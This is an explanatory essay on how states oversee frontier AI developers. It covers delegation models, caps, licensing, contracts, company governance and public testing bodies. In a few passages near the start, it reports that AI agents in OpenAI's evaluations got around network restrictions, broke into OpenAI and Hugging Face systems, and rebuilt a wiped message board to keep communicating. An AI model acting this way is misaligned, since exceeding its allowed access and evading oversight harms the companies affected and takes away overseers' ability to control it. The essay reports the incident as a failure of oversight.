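# How governments oversee the leaders of dominant AI developers

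## What a state hands over when it relies on a technical leader

Government oversight of frontier AI developers is the mix of law, contracts, testing and informal pressure that states use to try to influence the companies, loosely called laboratories, that train the most capable general AI models. The leading American developers are commercial businesses that began their work without a government commission, and officials who want to judge their products depend a good deal on the people who made them. Governments have similarly relied on the physicists who ran the atomic bomb projects, naval reactor engineers, central bankers and aircraft manufacturers. In each case, they had to give experts room to work while holding them accountable for what they produced.

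A technical leader is someone who directs work that the state needs or fears and that officials cannot do or fully judge themselves. J. Robert Oppenheimer was one at Los Alamos. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, are in a similar position now, except that neither works for the government.

### Who knows what when a model is ready

When someone must decide whether a newly trained model is safe to release, the laboratory's engineers know the most. They watched the model in training, ran the tests, and know which tests they trust. But each engineer sees only part of the work and may not understand what they see. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got around network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face,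 a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

The chief executive receives a summary of the test results and considers it alongside things the engineers may not know, such as what a delay would cost and what rivals are about to release. The board knows mostly what the chief executive tells it. The state's testers can try the model themselves, but on terms the laboratory has accepted, and they cannot easily learn of a worrying result the laboratory never mentioned. The minister reads an account of what the testers found. In the United States, it is not obvious which official would fill the minister's role. The main testing body is in the Commerce Department, while Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence,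 heads the president's new Super Intelligence Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

Officials sometimes know things that the laboratory does not. In mid-2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts that, according to Anthropic's statement, officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards but gave the company no evidence or specifics. Press reports suggested that Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, had alerted the government. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Amazon had its own interest in the matter, since its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the November offer price, based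 on figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Much about the episode remains classified or disputed, so outsiders cannot say whether the government was right. The Cairo Review's narrower conclusion holds either way: laboratories, cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House appear to have improvised a decision because nobody had settled who had the authority to make it.

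### Principals, agents and limits

Economists and political scientists have a vocabulary for this. The principal is the party that delegates a task, and the agent is the party that carries it out, with knowledge or aims of its own. Information asymmetry means that the agent knows things about the work that the principal cannot readily observe. (A formal theory of delegation works out how much freedom a principal should then give.)

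The terms "principal" and "agent" fit a government and a frontier developer imperfectly, because in the textbook case the principal picks the agent and sets the task, and here the government did neither. The government hands over judgement by letting the laboratory decide which dangers to test for, which results are reassuring enough, and when to go ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe control over AI as something people give away "one delegation at a time". They also separate technical control, meaning whether anyone can monitor or stop a system, from institutional control, meaning whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. A laboratory could have technical control without institutional control if it had a working off switch but nobody in a position to order its use.

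The usual remedy is bounded autonomy, in which leaders choose their methods within limits that someone else sets and can enforce. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A few weeks earlier, the commentator thezvi had read the company's prospectus to mean that it would admit outside evaluators but would not slow frontier development on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Both can be true, since a company may delay one unsafe model without slowing its research as a whole. But Amodei set that limit himself, and his promise gives officials no way to enforce it.

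### Two meanings of being accountable

A government can hold a technical leader to account for results or for procedure. To judge results, it asks what happened after a model's release, such as whether the model helped someone break into a hospital's network. Judging procedure means asking how the leader reached the decision, which tests the staff ran, who objected, and what response they got.

Results are harder to misrepresent, but they come late and depend heavily on luck, and some harms can't be undone. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge the decision rather than the outcome, by checking whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. The record would then make a reasonable decision defensible even if it turned out badly. To show the danger of judging by outcomes,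 they give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

A reviewer of procedure must be able to tell a reasonable decision from one that is only well documented, and a state that relies on a technical leader is short of the knowledge to do this. A laboratory that designs its own tests can follow them exactly and learn little. *Who Can Say No?* also argues by analogy with other fields, from rocket launches to football refereeing, and nobody has yet tried its scheme in a laboratory. A state that cannot judge procedure well will also want some control over results, and a state that judges by results will want some control over procedure where those results could be catastrophic.

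The other distinction is between answering questions and facing consequences. A leader who must explain a decision to a committee is answerable. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the word accountability only when the explanation can lead to a consequence such as a correction, a remedy, a change in the institution or a penalty. Public bodies can fall short of this as easily as companies. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the government's AI testing centre had stopped publishing its reports. It was still not publishing its research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

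### The chain of delegation

Authority over the release of an AI system passes down a chain. The public elects a government, the government relies on a laboratory, the laboratory's owners choose a board, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff. Information has to pass back up the same chain. Any one of these relationships can fail even if the others work.

- Between public and government, voters may have no means of telling how well officials are doing. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and then kept it from the public, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month.
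- Between government and laboratory, cooperation may rest on goodwill. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a 30-day voluntary pathway for giving the government access to models before release, and he declined to require a licence. The Cairo Review adds that several AI executives reportedly now think officials expect early access whatever the rules say. An expectation of that kind works until a laboratory refuses.
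- Between owners and board, the duty itself may be vague. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' profit. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought that Anthropic's arrangements left it wide leeway in measuring that benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test when the public benefit becomes costly.
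- Between board and chief executive, the same people may sit on both sides. Amodei is a director of Anthropic, and Daniela Amodei, its president, chairs the board.
- Between chief executive and staff, a warning may never rise. The unexplained traffic at OpenAI in May is an example, and no amount of diligence at the top would have helped until somebody below had understood it.

The OpenAI case points to a further link, between the staff and the AI agents they hand work to. No person directed the individual steps of the break-in. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

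Strength in one part of oversight cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, government testers may find a serious flaw but have no power to delay the release, while a regulator with that power may never hear of the flaw. More generally, Rosenbacke and colleagues write that different parties now hold the three capacities to build, to check and to stop, and that no structure connects them.

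### Who controls the leading developers

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), a company whose only initial members are the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share. Public shareholders can therefore never outvote the founders on such matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

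On paper, the trust has final say over who governs the company, but two accounts of the details suggest its power is weaker. According to *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, published by the aggregator HeadTopics, the trust chooses three of the seven directors outright. Its nominee for the seventh seat, which could break a tie, needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The commentator thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both accounts are secondary, so the filing itself should settle any dispute over the exact terms. No part of the structure they describe gives a government a vote.

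Founder control is common among the other developers. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces parts of Anthropic's design to the two men's companies. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Musk controls SpaceX, which took over his AI company, xAI, early in 2026. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold most of the votes. OpenAI is the exception. Under its October 2025 reorganisation, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors, though it owned only about a quarter of the company at the time.

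China's leading laboratories are also largely private or quasi-private firms. The Cairo Review describes Beijing as steering them through model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power. It argues that seizing the firms outright would drive away the researchers who make them valuable.

### The public bodies that watch them

Four kinds of public body matter most to these companies in the United States and Europe, and their legal powers differ widely.

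- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for dangers such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons under voluntary agreements with developers, and the functions in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* include no power to compel a test or block a release.
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, also tests models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to demand access.
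- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, under which the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the European market and fine its provider.
- US state attorneys general can sue under state law, and California's can seek up to $1 million for each violation of that state's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency.

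Much of the American arrangement depends on CAISI, a centre within NIST, the federal standards institute. The NIST page uses the centre's new name, adopted after Trump told federal agencies in September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The page describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government and makes it responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The same small staff must therefore examine the companies and help promote their interests.

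The centre's position is also insecure. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the White House had asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. Congress could make the centre more secure by writing it into law, and Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) that the House Science Committee advanced a bill to do so in June.

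### The difference in means

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's account of its filing. At that rate, the company took in CAISI's annual budget roughly every 80 minutes and the British institute's in under eleven hours. Anthropic had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, about 7,000 times CAISI's annual budget.

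An examiner does not need to spend as much as the company it examines, and bank supervisors never have. But thorough AI testing takes a lot of computing power and needs specialists whom the laboratories are also trying to hire. A testing body with $10 million will probably have to borrow both from the companies or limit itself to a few questions about a few models.

Whoever has to build an arrangement between a state and a technical leader, or judge an existing one, has seven tasks:

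- decide how much to delegate, given what officials can and cannot observe;
- choose the legal tie, which may be ownership, a contract, a licence or no more than a promise;
- write the mandate, the statement of what the leader must achieve and may decide, and list the decisions that need the state's consent;
- get information about the work from sources that the leader does not wholly control;
- keep a power to halt or reverse a training run, a release or a use of a model;
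- hold leaders and boards to account, and replace them if it comes to that;
- check the whole, as one can with the voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

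## How much freedom to give: information and incentives

Economists have studied how much to delegate since Bengt Holmström set out the problem in 1977. In his model, the principal cannot pay the agent for good decisions and can only restrict which decisions the agent may make. The model fits governments and frontier developers fairly well, because a state does not set a chief executive's pay. The standard version can be solved by hand.

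### The delegation model

Suppose someone must decide how widely to release a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (the most cautious release that could ever be right) to 1 (the boldest). The right point, θ, depends on how dangerous the model is, and only the laboratory's leader can see θ. The state knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It wants the release to equal θ, whereas the leader wants θ + b, where b is the leader's bias toward going further. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual release and the one it wanted, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1.

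If the state decides without knowing θ, its best choice is the midpoint, and its expected loss is the average of (θ − 1/2)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it gives the leader full freedom, the leader always overshoots the state's preferred choice by b, and the state loses b². The state therefore does better by giving full freedom when b is below about 0.29.

The state can also let the leader choose anything up to a cap, c. The leader chooses c whenever θ is above c − b. The release is then the same whatever θ is, so the best cap equals the average θ in those cases. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives this condition for a wider family of models. In this model, the average θ above c − b is (1 + c − b)/2, and setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b.

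For b up to 1/2, the state's loss under this cap has two parts:

- When θ is below 1 − 2b, the leader chooses freely and the state loses b², which contributes b²(1 − 2b) to the average.
- When θ is above 1 − 2b, the release stays at 1 − b, and the error runs evenly from b too far to b too little. Integrating the squared error over that range gives (2/3)b³.

The total expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proves that no other rule has a lower expected loss in this setting, even if the state may use lotteries. The paper credits Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano with the result for rules without lotteries. Once b passes 1/2, the best cap stays at 1/2 and the leader always chooses it, so the state in effect decides alone.

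The state could instead keep the decision and ask the leader for advice. A biased leader will exaggerate, and the state will discount what it hears. When b = 0.2, the leader can credibly convey in a single message only whether θ lies above or below 0.1, the point at which the leader is indifferent between the state's two responses. When b is 1/4 or more, no single message is credible.

| How the release is settled | State's expected loss, b = 0.2 | State's expected loss, b = 0.35 |
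|---|---|---|
| State decides blind | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| State decides after one message of advice | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Leader decides freely | 0.040 | 0.123 |
| Leader decides up to a cap of 1 − b | 0.029 | 0.065 |

At b = 0.35, a leader with full freedom does worse for the state than an official who knows nothing, but a leader under a cap does better. So a government that considers a laboratory too self-interested to trust does not have to take over the decision. With a cap, it can still use the leader's knowledge in the dangerous cases, where θ is low and the leader chooses to stay below the cap.

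Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal does better by delegating a decision than by asking for advice, unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Leaders who expect a veto will shape their proposals to what officials will accept, so the proposals carry less information. A cap avoids this problem because the state sets it before seeing any proposal.

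### What the bias and the cap could be

A laboratory's b could come from revenue, prestige or a sincere belief that a model's benefits outweigh risks that officials take more seriously. It need not involve bad faith. Money already committed probably increases b, since a laboratory with computing bills as large as Anthropic's loses a lot by waiting.

The cap could be a rule that only approved customers may use a model until outsiders have tested it, or a limit on the computing power a laboratory may use for a training run without consent. To enforce either, officials need to find out what the laboratory did, which is easier than judging how dangerous the model is. A cap on training runs depends much more on fines and the chance of detection, because training runs are easier to hide than public releases.

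Even the best cap will sometimes hold back a release that the state would have wanted. With b = 0.2 and a cap of 0.8, this happens whenever θ is above 0.8, or one time in five. Critics can then point to a harmless product that the rule delayed, but this alone does not show that officials set the cap too low.

When a leader makes many decisions, the state can cap their total. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) finds that such a joint budget is worth granting even to leaders so biased that a separate cap on each decision would leave them no freedom. Suppose a leader makes two decisions of the kind described above, with the same bias of 1/2 or more on each. If the state fixes their sum at 1, its expected loss is 1/12, half of what it would lose by making both decisions without the leader's information. The leader wants more of both but is equally biased on each, and so divides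 the total as the state would. In a laboratory, the budget might be a yearly allowance of computing power for new models. The method fails if the leader's bias differs between the two items. With a single allowance for training and safety testing, for example, a leader who cares mostly about capability could leave too little for the tests.

### Formal and real authority

So far the state has set a limit and not intervened further. Many proposals for AI would instead require an official to approve each release. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why this approval may give the official little control. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. An uninformed superior can always overrule a subordinate but will usually approve the subordinate's proposal, for fear of choosing something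 worse.

In their model, the superior learns the facts with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior imposes their own preferred project. If only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, the subordinate's preferred project goes through. If officials understood one release in ten and a laboratory understood nine in ten, the laboratory would in practice decide 81 per cent of the releases that the law reserved for a minister.

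The state can raise E by hiring examiners, but subordinates then have less reason to investigate, because their private gain from learning the facts is proportional to 1 − E. An official who overrules the laboratory half the time halves that gain. This may matter little for knowledge that a laboratory needs anyway to build and sell its model, but more for safety tests that it runs mainly to satisfy the approver. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates may pass on less information when their superior has formal authority and sufficiently different aims, because they fear what the superior would do with it.

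Overload and urgency also move real authority downward. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait until the annual report to get involved usually have to accept it. Officials who first see a finished model at the start of the 30-day window in President Trump's June order may be in a similar position, with a launch already planned and little time to investigate.

In their model, the subordinate's favourite project always does the superior some good, so approving it is better than refusing. That assumption is doubtful here, because if a proposed release could be catastrophic, an official who doesn't understand it may do better to refuse.

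### Rewarding what can be measured

Capability is easier to measure than safety. A laboratory can count users, revenue and benchmark scores, but a flaw can go unnoticed until it does harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when one person divides their attention between tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure, a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the others. In its example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and clear writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her classes the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

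The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. In some cases, the best contract is a fixed wage, even when the employer has a good measure of output. Holmstrom and Milgrom give this as one reason firms use bonuses less than simpler theories predict. They cite research on the electronics industry, where companies tend to employ their own sales staff when parts of the job are hard to measure. A government that awarded contracts to whichever laboratory topped a capability ranking would make the mistake they describe, since every week a laboratory spent on tests would reduce its chance of winning.

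The state cannot weaken most of these rewards, because customers and shareholders provide them, but it can use two other remedies from the same paper. The employer can forbid or restrict the competing activity, which Holmstrom and Milgrom find most useful where performance is hard to assess. A cap on releases is one such constraint. The employer can also give the measurable tasks to people with strong incentives and the unmeasurable ones to people on flat pay. A laboratory could do this by keeping its safety testers' pay and promotion independent of launch dates. But the chief executive oversees both groups and keeps the combined incentive, so separating the jobs helps only if the testers' findings can affect what the laboratory does.

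Regulators might prefer to measure safety directly and attach rewards to the results. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, establish when such a rule can work. They imagine a regulator that sees only a model's outputs. A provider pays to enter the market, and its licence limits what it can earn according to how the model does in tests. The regulator wants providers with non-compliant models to expect a loss and stay out, while those with compliant models expect a profit. Singh and colleagues prove that this is possible only if every random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. (The set of failing test distributions must also be closed, a technical condition about its boundary.)

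Checklists often violate that condition. Suppose a rule allows an error rate of at most 10 per cent on each of two tasks. One model has error rates of 2 per cent on the first task and 16 per cent on the second, and another has the reverse, so both fail. If the provider sends each request to one of the two with equal probability, the service averages 9 per cent on both tasks and passes, although neither model has improved. The regulator can prevent this by tightening the rule until all such mixtures fail, but it will then also reject an honest provider whose single model has a 9 per cent error rate on each task. Singh and colleagues tested their method on fairness rules and on models that rely on misleading cues in the data, which are much narrower problems than the dangers that governments fear from frontier models.

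### Hold-up on both sides

Hold-up means using the other side's dependence to extract better terms after it has made a commitment. Suppose a laboratory could spend $100 million on a secure site for government work, which would be worth $150 million to the state and $20 million to anyone else. Before construction, both sides would gain from agreeing on a price of $125 million. Once the site is built, the state could offer only $30 million, and the laboratory would do better to accept because anyone else would pay at most $20 million. A laboratory that expects this will not build the site, so a worthwhile project is lost.

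The leader can also use the state's dependence to win concessions. Once ministries have arranged their work around one company's model, replacing it may take months, and meanwhile the company can raise its price, refuse a particular use or resist a new safety rule. A technical leader can threaten to resign and take essential staff along. The delegation model leaves out this bargaining power because the agent in it accepts whatever cap the principal sets. In practice, a state that cannot do without a leader can impose only limits that the leader prefers to leaving.

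Michael Riordan argued in 1990, as Aghion and Tirole recount, that a principal (here, the state) who knows more can more easily expropriate what an agent (the laboratory) has invested. A laboratory may therefore resist giving officials its accounts even if it has nothing to hide about safety. A state that wants candid safety reports could promise not to share them with the people who negotiate its contracts.

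Governments need to change the terms when they learn of a new danger, but a laboratory can't easily tell such a change from opportunism. Even if the officials who restricted Fable 5 had a good reason, an investor who sees only the restriction will factor in the risk of another. Officials could reduce that risk by deciding in advance what evidence will justify a change and who will review it.

### How rivals change each leader's incentives

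Rosenbacke and colleagues describe companies that can each slow only their own work, so each may go faster than any of them thinks wise. A company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly describes a mismatch between immediate competitive pressure and long-term safety concerns.

The delegation model can include rivalry between laboratories with one more assumption. Suppose that two laboratories have equally dangerous models, and that each leader would go 0.2 beyond θ without a rival. Suppose also that each adds half the distance the rival goes beyond θ. If both go x beyond θ, then x = 0.2 + x/2, so x = 0.4. Each leader now acts as if their bias had doubled, though neither cares less about safety than before. Under full freedom, the state's expected loss from each laboratory rises from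 0.040 to 0.160, nearly double the loss from deciding without knowing θ. Capping both laboratories at 0.6 reduces the expected loss from each to 0.075.

A cap on one laboratory alone has a more mixed effect. When θ is 0.5 and neither laboratory has a cap, both go to 0.9. If a cap of 0.6 binds one of them, the other goes to 0.75, because it has less to keep up with. That is still too far, and it may win the capped company's customers. A rival that treated the cap as a chance to get ahead might speed up. The example assumes that each laboratory responds to a change by the other with a change half as large, and it would be hard to find out how strongly real laboratories respond to one another.

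The same difficulty arises between countries. Rosenbacke and colleagues report Amodei's view that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. A national cap covers only the laboratories within a government's reach, and their leaders will still react to laboratories outside it.

### When the assumptions fail

Officials can at best guess how large a leader's bias might be. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that a state which wants to limit its worst possible loss should design the rule for the largest bias it thinks possible. This holds even if the bias and the danger are related. The usual advice to give a more biased leader less freedom is less well supported. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) shows that when θ can take only a few values, a small increase in bias generally does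 not shrink the best set of permitted decisions.

The bias may also vary with the danger. *Random Cap* (2026) treats a constant bias as a more restrictive assumption than squared losses, which mainly keep the mathematics manageable. In AI, the most dangerous models may also be the most profitable, and a leader would then be most biased when θ is low. Ball and Gao recount Melumad and Shibano's finding that if the bias changes enough with θ, the state should offer just two options, such as a restricted release and a general one. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough. A simple cap is therefore safest with a leader who already broadly agrees with the state.

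No one can say that every level of danger is equally likely, either. If the state knows nothing about the odds, He and colleagues show, no fixed rule can keep its worst-case loss below b² for b up to 1/2. Full freedom and a cap of 1 − b both achieve a worst-case loss of b². Adding the cap therefore doesn't increase the state's worst-case loss, and the state gains on average if the odds turn out to be roughly even.

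Lotteries over the permitted decisions can reduce the worst expected loss below b². In the best scheme that He and colleagues find, the state always permits a standard option, always forbids a band just above it, and permits a range of bolder options beyond that band, with limits drawn at random. By their formula, this cuts the worst expected loss from 0.0400 to 0.0393 at b = 0.2, and from 0.123 to 0.104 at b = 0.35. The gain at the smaller bias is trivial, and a minister would struggle to defend drawing lots over the release of a dangerous model.

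The leader may not know θ either, as the unexplained traffic at OpenAI showed. Ball and Gao study an agent who has to work to learn the facts, and find that when the bias is small, the principal should prohibit the decisions closest to what an uninformed agent would choose. If a leader who had skipped the tests would settle for a medium-sized release, the state should allow a small one or a large one but nothing in between. Skipping the tests then leaves the leader worse off. In this model, the state can even prefer a slightly biased leader to an unbiased one, because it gives up less to discourage the biased leader from staying uninformed.

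The basic model also treats the release as a single decision, whereas laboratories release new models every few months. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, study a principal who faces a long series of such decisions, and find that a threshold is still best when biases are small. Their principal is long-lived and the agents are short-lived. American oversight looks more like the reverse, since administrations change while founders with voting control can stay for decades. One president's promise to leave laboratories alone below a certain limit may not bind the next. Repetition does allow the state to start with a low cap and raise it as a laboratory builds a good record, provided early mistakes are survivable.

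The assumption that errors in both directions are equally harmful is harder to accept. A release that is too cautious delays some benefits, while one that is too bold could do lasting harm. Suppose that going too far harms the state k times as much as an equal error on the cautious side. By the earlier calculation, the best cap is then 1 − b√k. With b = 0.2 and k = 9, the cap falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The state's expected loss is now 0.360 under full freedom and 0.188 under a blind decision, which the state would set at 0.25. Delegation under the cap is still best, but its expected loss of 0.168 is only about a tenth lower than that of the blind decision. With k = 9, a leader whose bias reaches 0.25 should get no freedom.

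Average loss is a poor guide when some errors are irreversible, because a state that suffers a catastrophe has no later cases to average it over. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that control over irreversible decisions is meaningful only if someone can prevent them beforehand. The case for leaving the leader any discretion over those decisions is weak unless the state has independent evidence about θ.

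Finally, the model assumes that the state wants what the public wants. Governments use the laboratories' products, collect taxes from them and in some cases invest in them, and may want to win the race with China as much as any chief executive does. Suppose that the public wants θ, the government wants θ + 0.15 and the leader wants θ + 0.2. The government disagrees only slightly with the leader, so it sets the cap that best serves its own aims, 1.1. The public's expected loss is then 0.038, compared with 0.029 under the cap that would serve it best and 0.040 with no cap. The public loses most of the benefit a cap could provide, even though the laboratory obeys the rule and the government has set it competently.

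## Choosing the legal tie between state and laboratory

A limit on a laboratory's decisions has force only if it rests on a promise, a law, a contract or a shareholding. Governments and researchers have considered eight main ties between the state and frontier developers. Roughly from least to most state control, they are a voluntary pledge, a disclosure statute, regulation of the company as an entity, a licence, a procurement contract, a public-private consortium, a public shareholding and full state ownership. The order is only rough because ownership does not always bring control. A government that owns a tenth of a company may have no more say over a release than any other shareholder, while a government that licenses releases can stop one.

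States can also combine ties. Since 2024 some researchers have used the term "soft nationalisation" for the US government gradually gaining more control over laboratories that stay in private hands. They reason that officials care most about particular uses, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and can control those without buying the companies. The Cairo Review, which adopts the term, predicts that reporting and testing will come first, followed by conditions on large training runs and releases, and then by classified work, dependence on government orders and priority access to chips. It predicts that outright seizure will become a serious option only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs.

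### Pledges and disclosure laws

Under a pledge, the laboratory keeps control of every decision and the state learns only what the laboratory chooses to show it. Pledges are quick and easy to make. Neither the testing pathway in President Trump's June order nor the White House accord of September needed a vote in Congress. Pledges are also easy to drop. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, but soon took it down.

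A disclosure statute requires companies to share some of this information but still lets them decide whether to release a model. California's 2025 law, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry, to make developers share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

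Legislators must also decide what a disclosure law covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a law covering only models with dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for those properties. The paper recommends that the law cover companies instead.

### Regulating the company

Their sample wording would apply the law to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. American law already regulates banks as companies and drugs as products. Regulators approve each drug because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its failure can make a safe account risky overnight.

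The main alternative is a threshold based on the model. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million. The threshold did not count the computing power a model uses to work through a question, yet the o1 models that OpenAI released that same month improve when they have more of it. The smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training is also hard to measure, because officials would have to decide whether to count failed runs or the computing that produced artificial training data. Companies would have an incentive to argue for whichever answer kept them under the threshold.

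Regulating the company also covers dangers that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of a secret algorithm or sabotage by an unvetted employee. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

A company could try to avoid the $1 billion threshold by dividing its research among four subsidiaries that each spend $300 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer to cheap but dangerous models from smaller developers, beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient.

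Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal specifies which companies the law would cover but not how much control the state would take. A covered company might only have to report new capabilities at regular intervals. It might have to appoint a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or bring in outside auditors for risky decisions. Under the strictest option, it might need an operating licence and face continuous inspection, as a nuclear power station does.

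### Licences

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a licence could grow out of simple notification. A company would first tell the government about a planned training run and later submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. Eventually it would need approval before training, as is required for some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. It would also need approval before release, based on independent tests. A company that refused to take part could not accumulate the advanced chips it needed.

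The state would then decide whether a project went ahead, and the company would decide how to carry it out. But Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that officials who understand little of what they read will tend to approve it. Belfield also uses training compute to determine which projects need approval, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections apply to his threshold. He accepts that his plans would be much less compelling if progress came to depend less on computing power. A legislature could avoid part of the problem by licensing the company rather than each project.

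Licensing can also protect the companies that already have licences. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who in the late 1970s ran the board that controlled American airline routes and fares. Kahn had argued that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies. He concluded that the airlines' influence over his own board was so entrenched that abolishing it was the only effective remedy. By then, the system had lasted about four decades, which suggests that a licensing regime can be slow to undo.

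### Contracts and consortia

A procurement contract gives the state the power of a customer. The laboratory decides what to build and whom else to sell it to, and the contract governs only the state's own use. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified systems but prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected, and by early 2026 the two sides were in open conflict. The Cairo Review interprets the dispute as one over who may define acceptable use, since the military did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful uses.

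In principle, either side can walk away from a contract, but the government may come to depend on the model. The government also has powers outside the contract, and Belfield notes that under the Defense Production Act it can make companies fill its orders before anyone else's. Through a contract, officials learn how a model performs on their own tasks but little about the next model in training. A closer arrangement is a government-owned laboratory run by a contractor, as in American nuclear weapons research.

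Belfield's own preference is a consortium in which the United States, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, Alphabet and Anthropic would jointly buy chips and train frontier models at secure sites. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay for different tiers of access, though he concedes that it became notorious for delays and overspending. He ranks the consortium against a private project and a purely national one:

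| | Private project | National project | Allied consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

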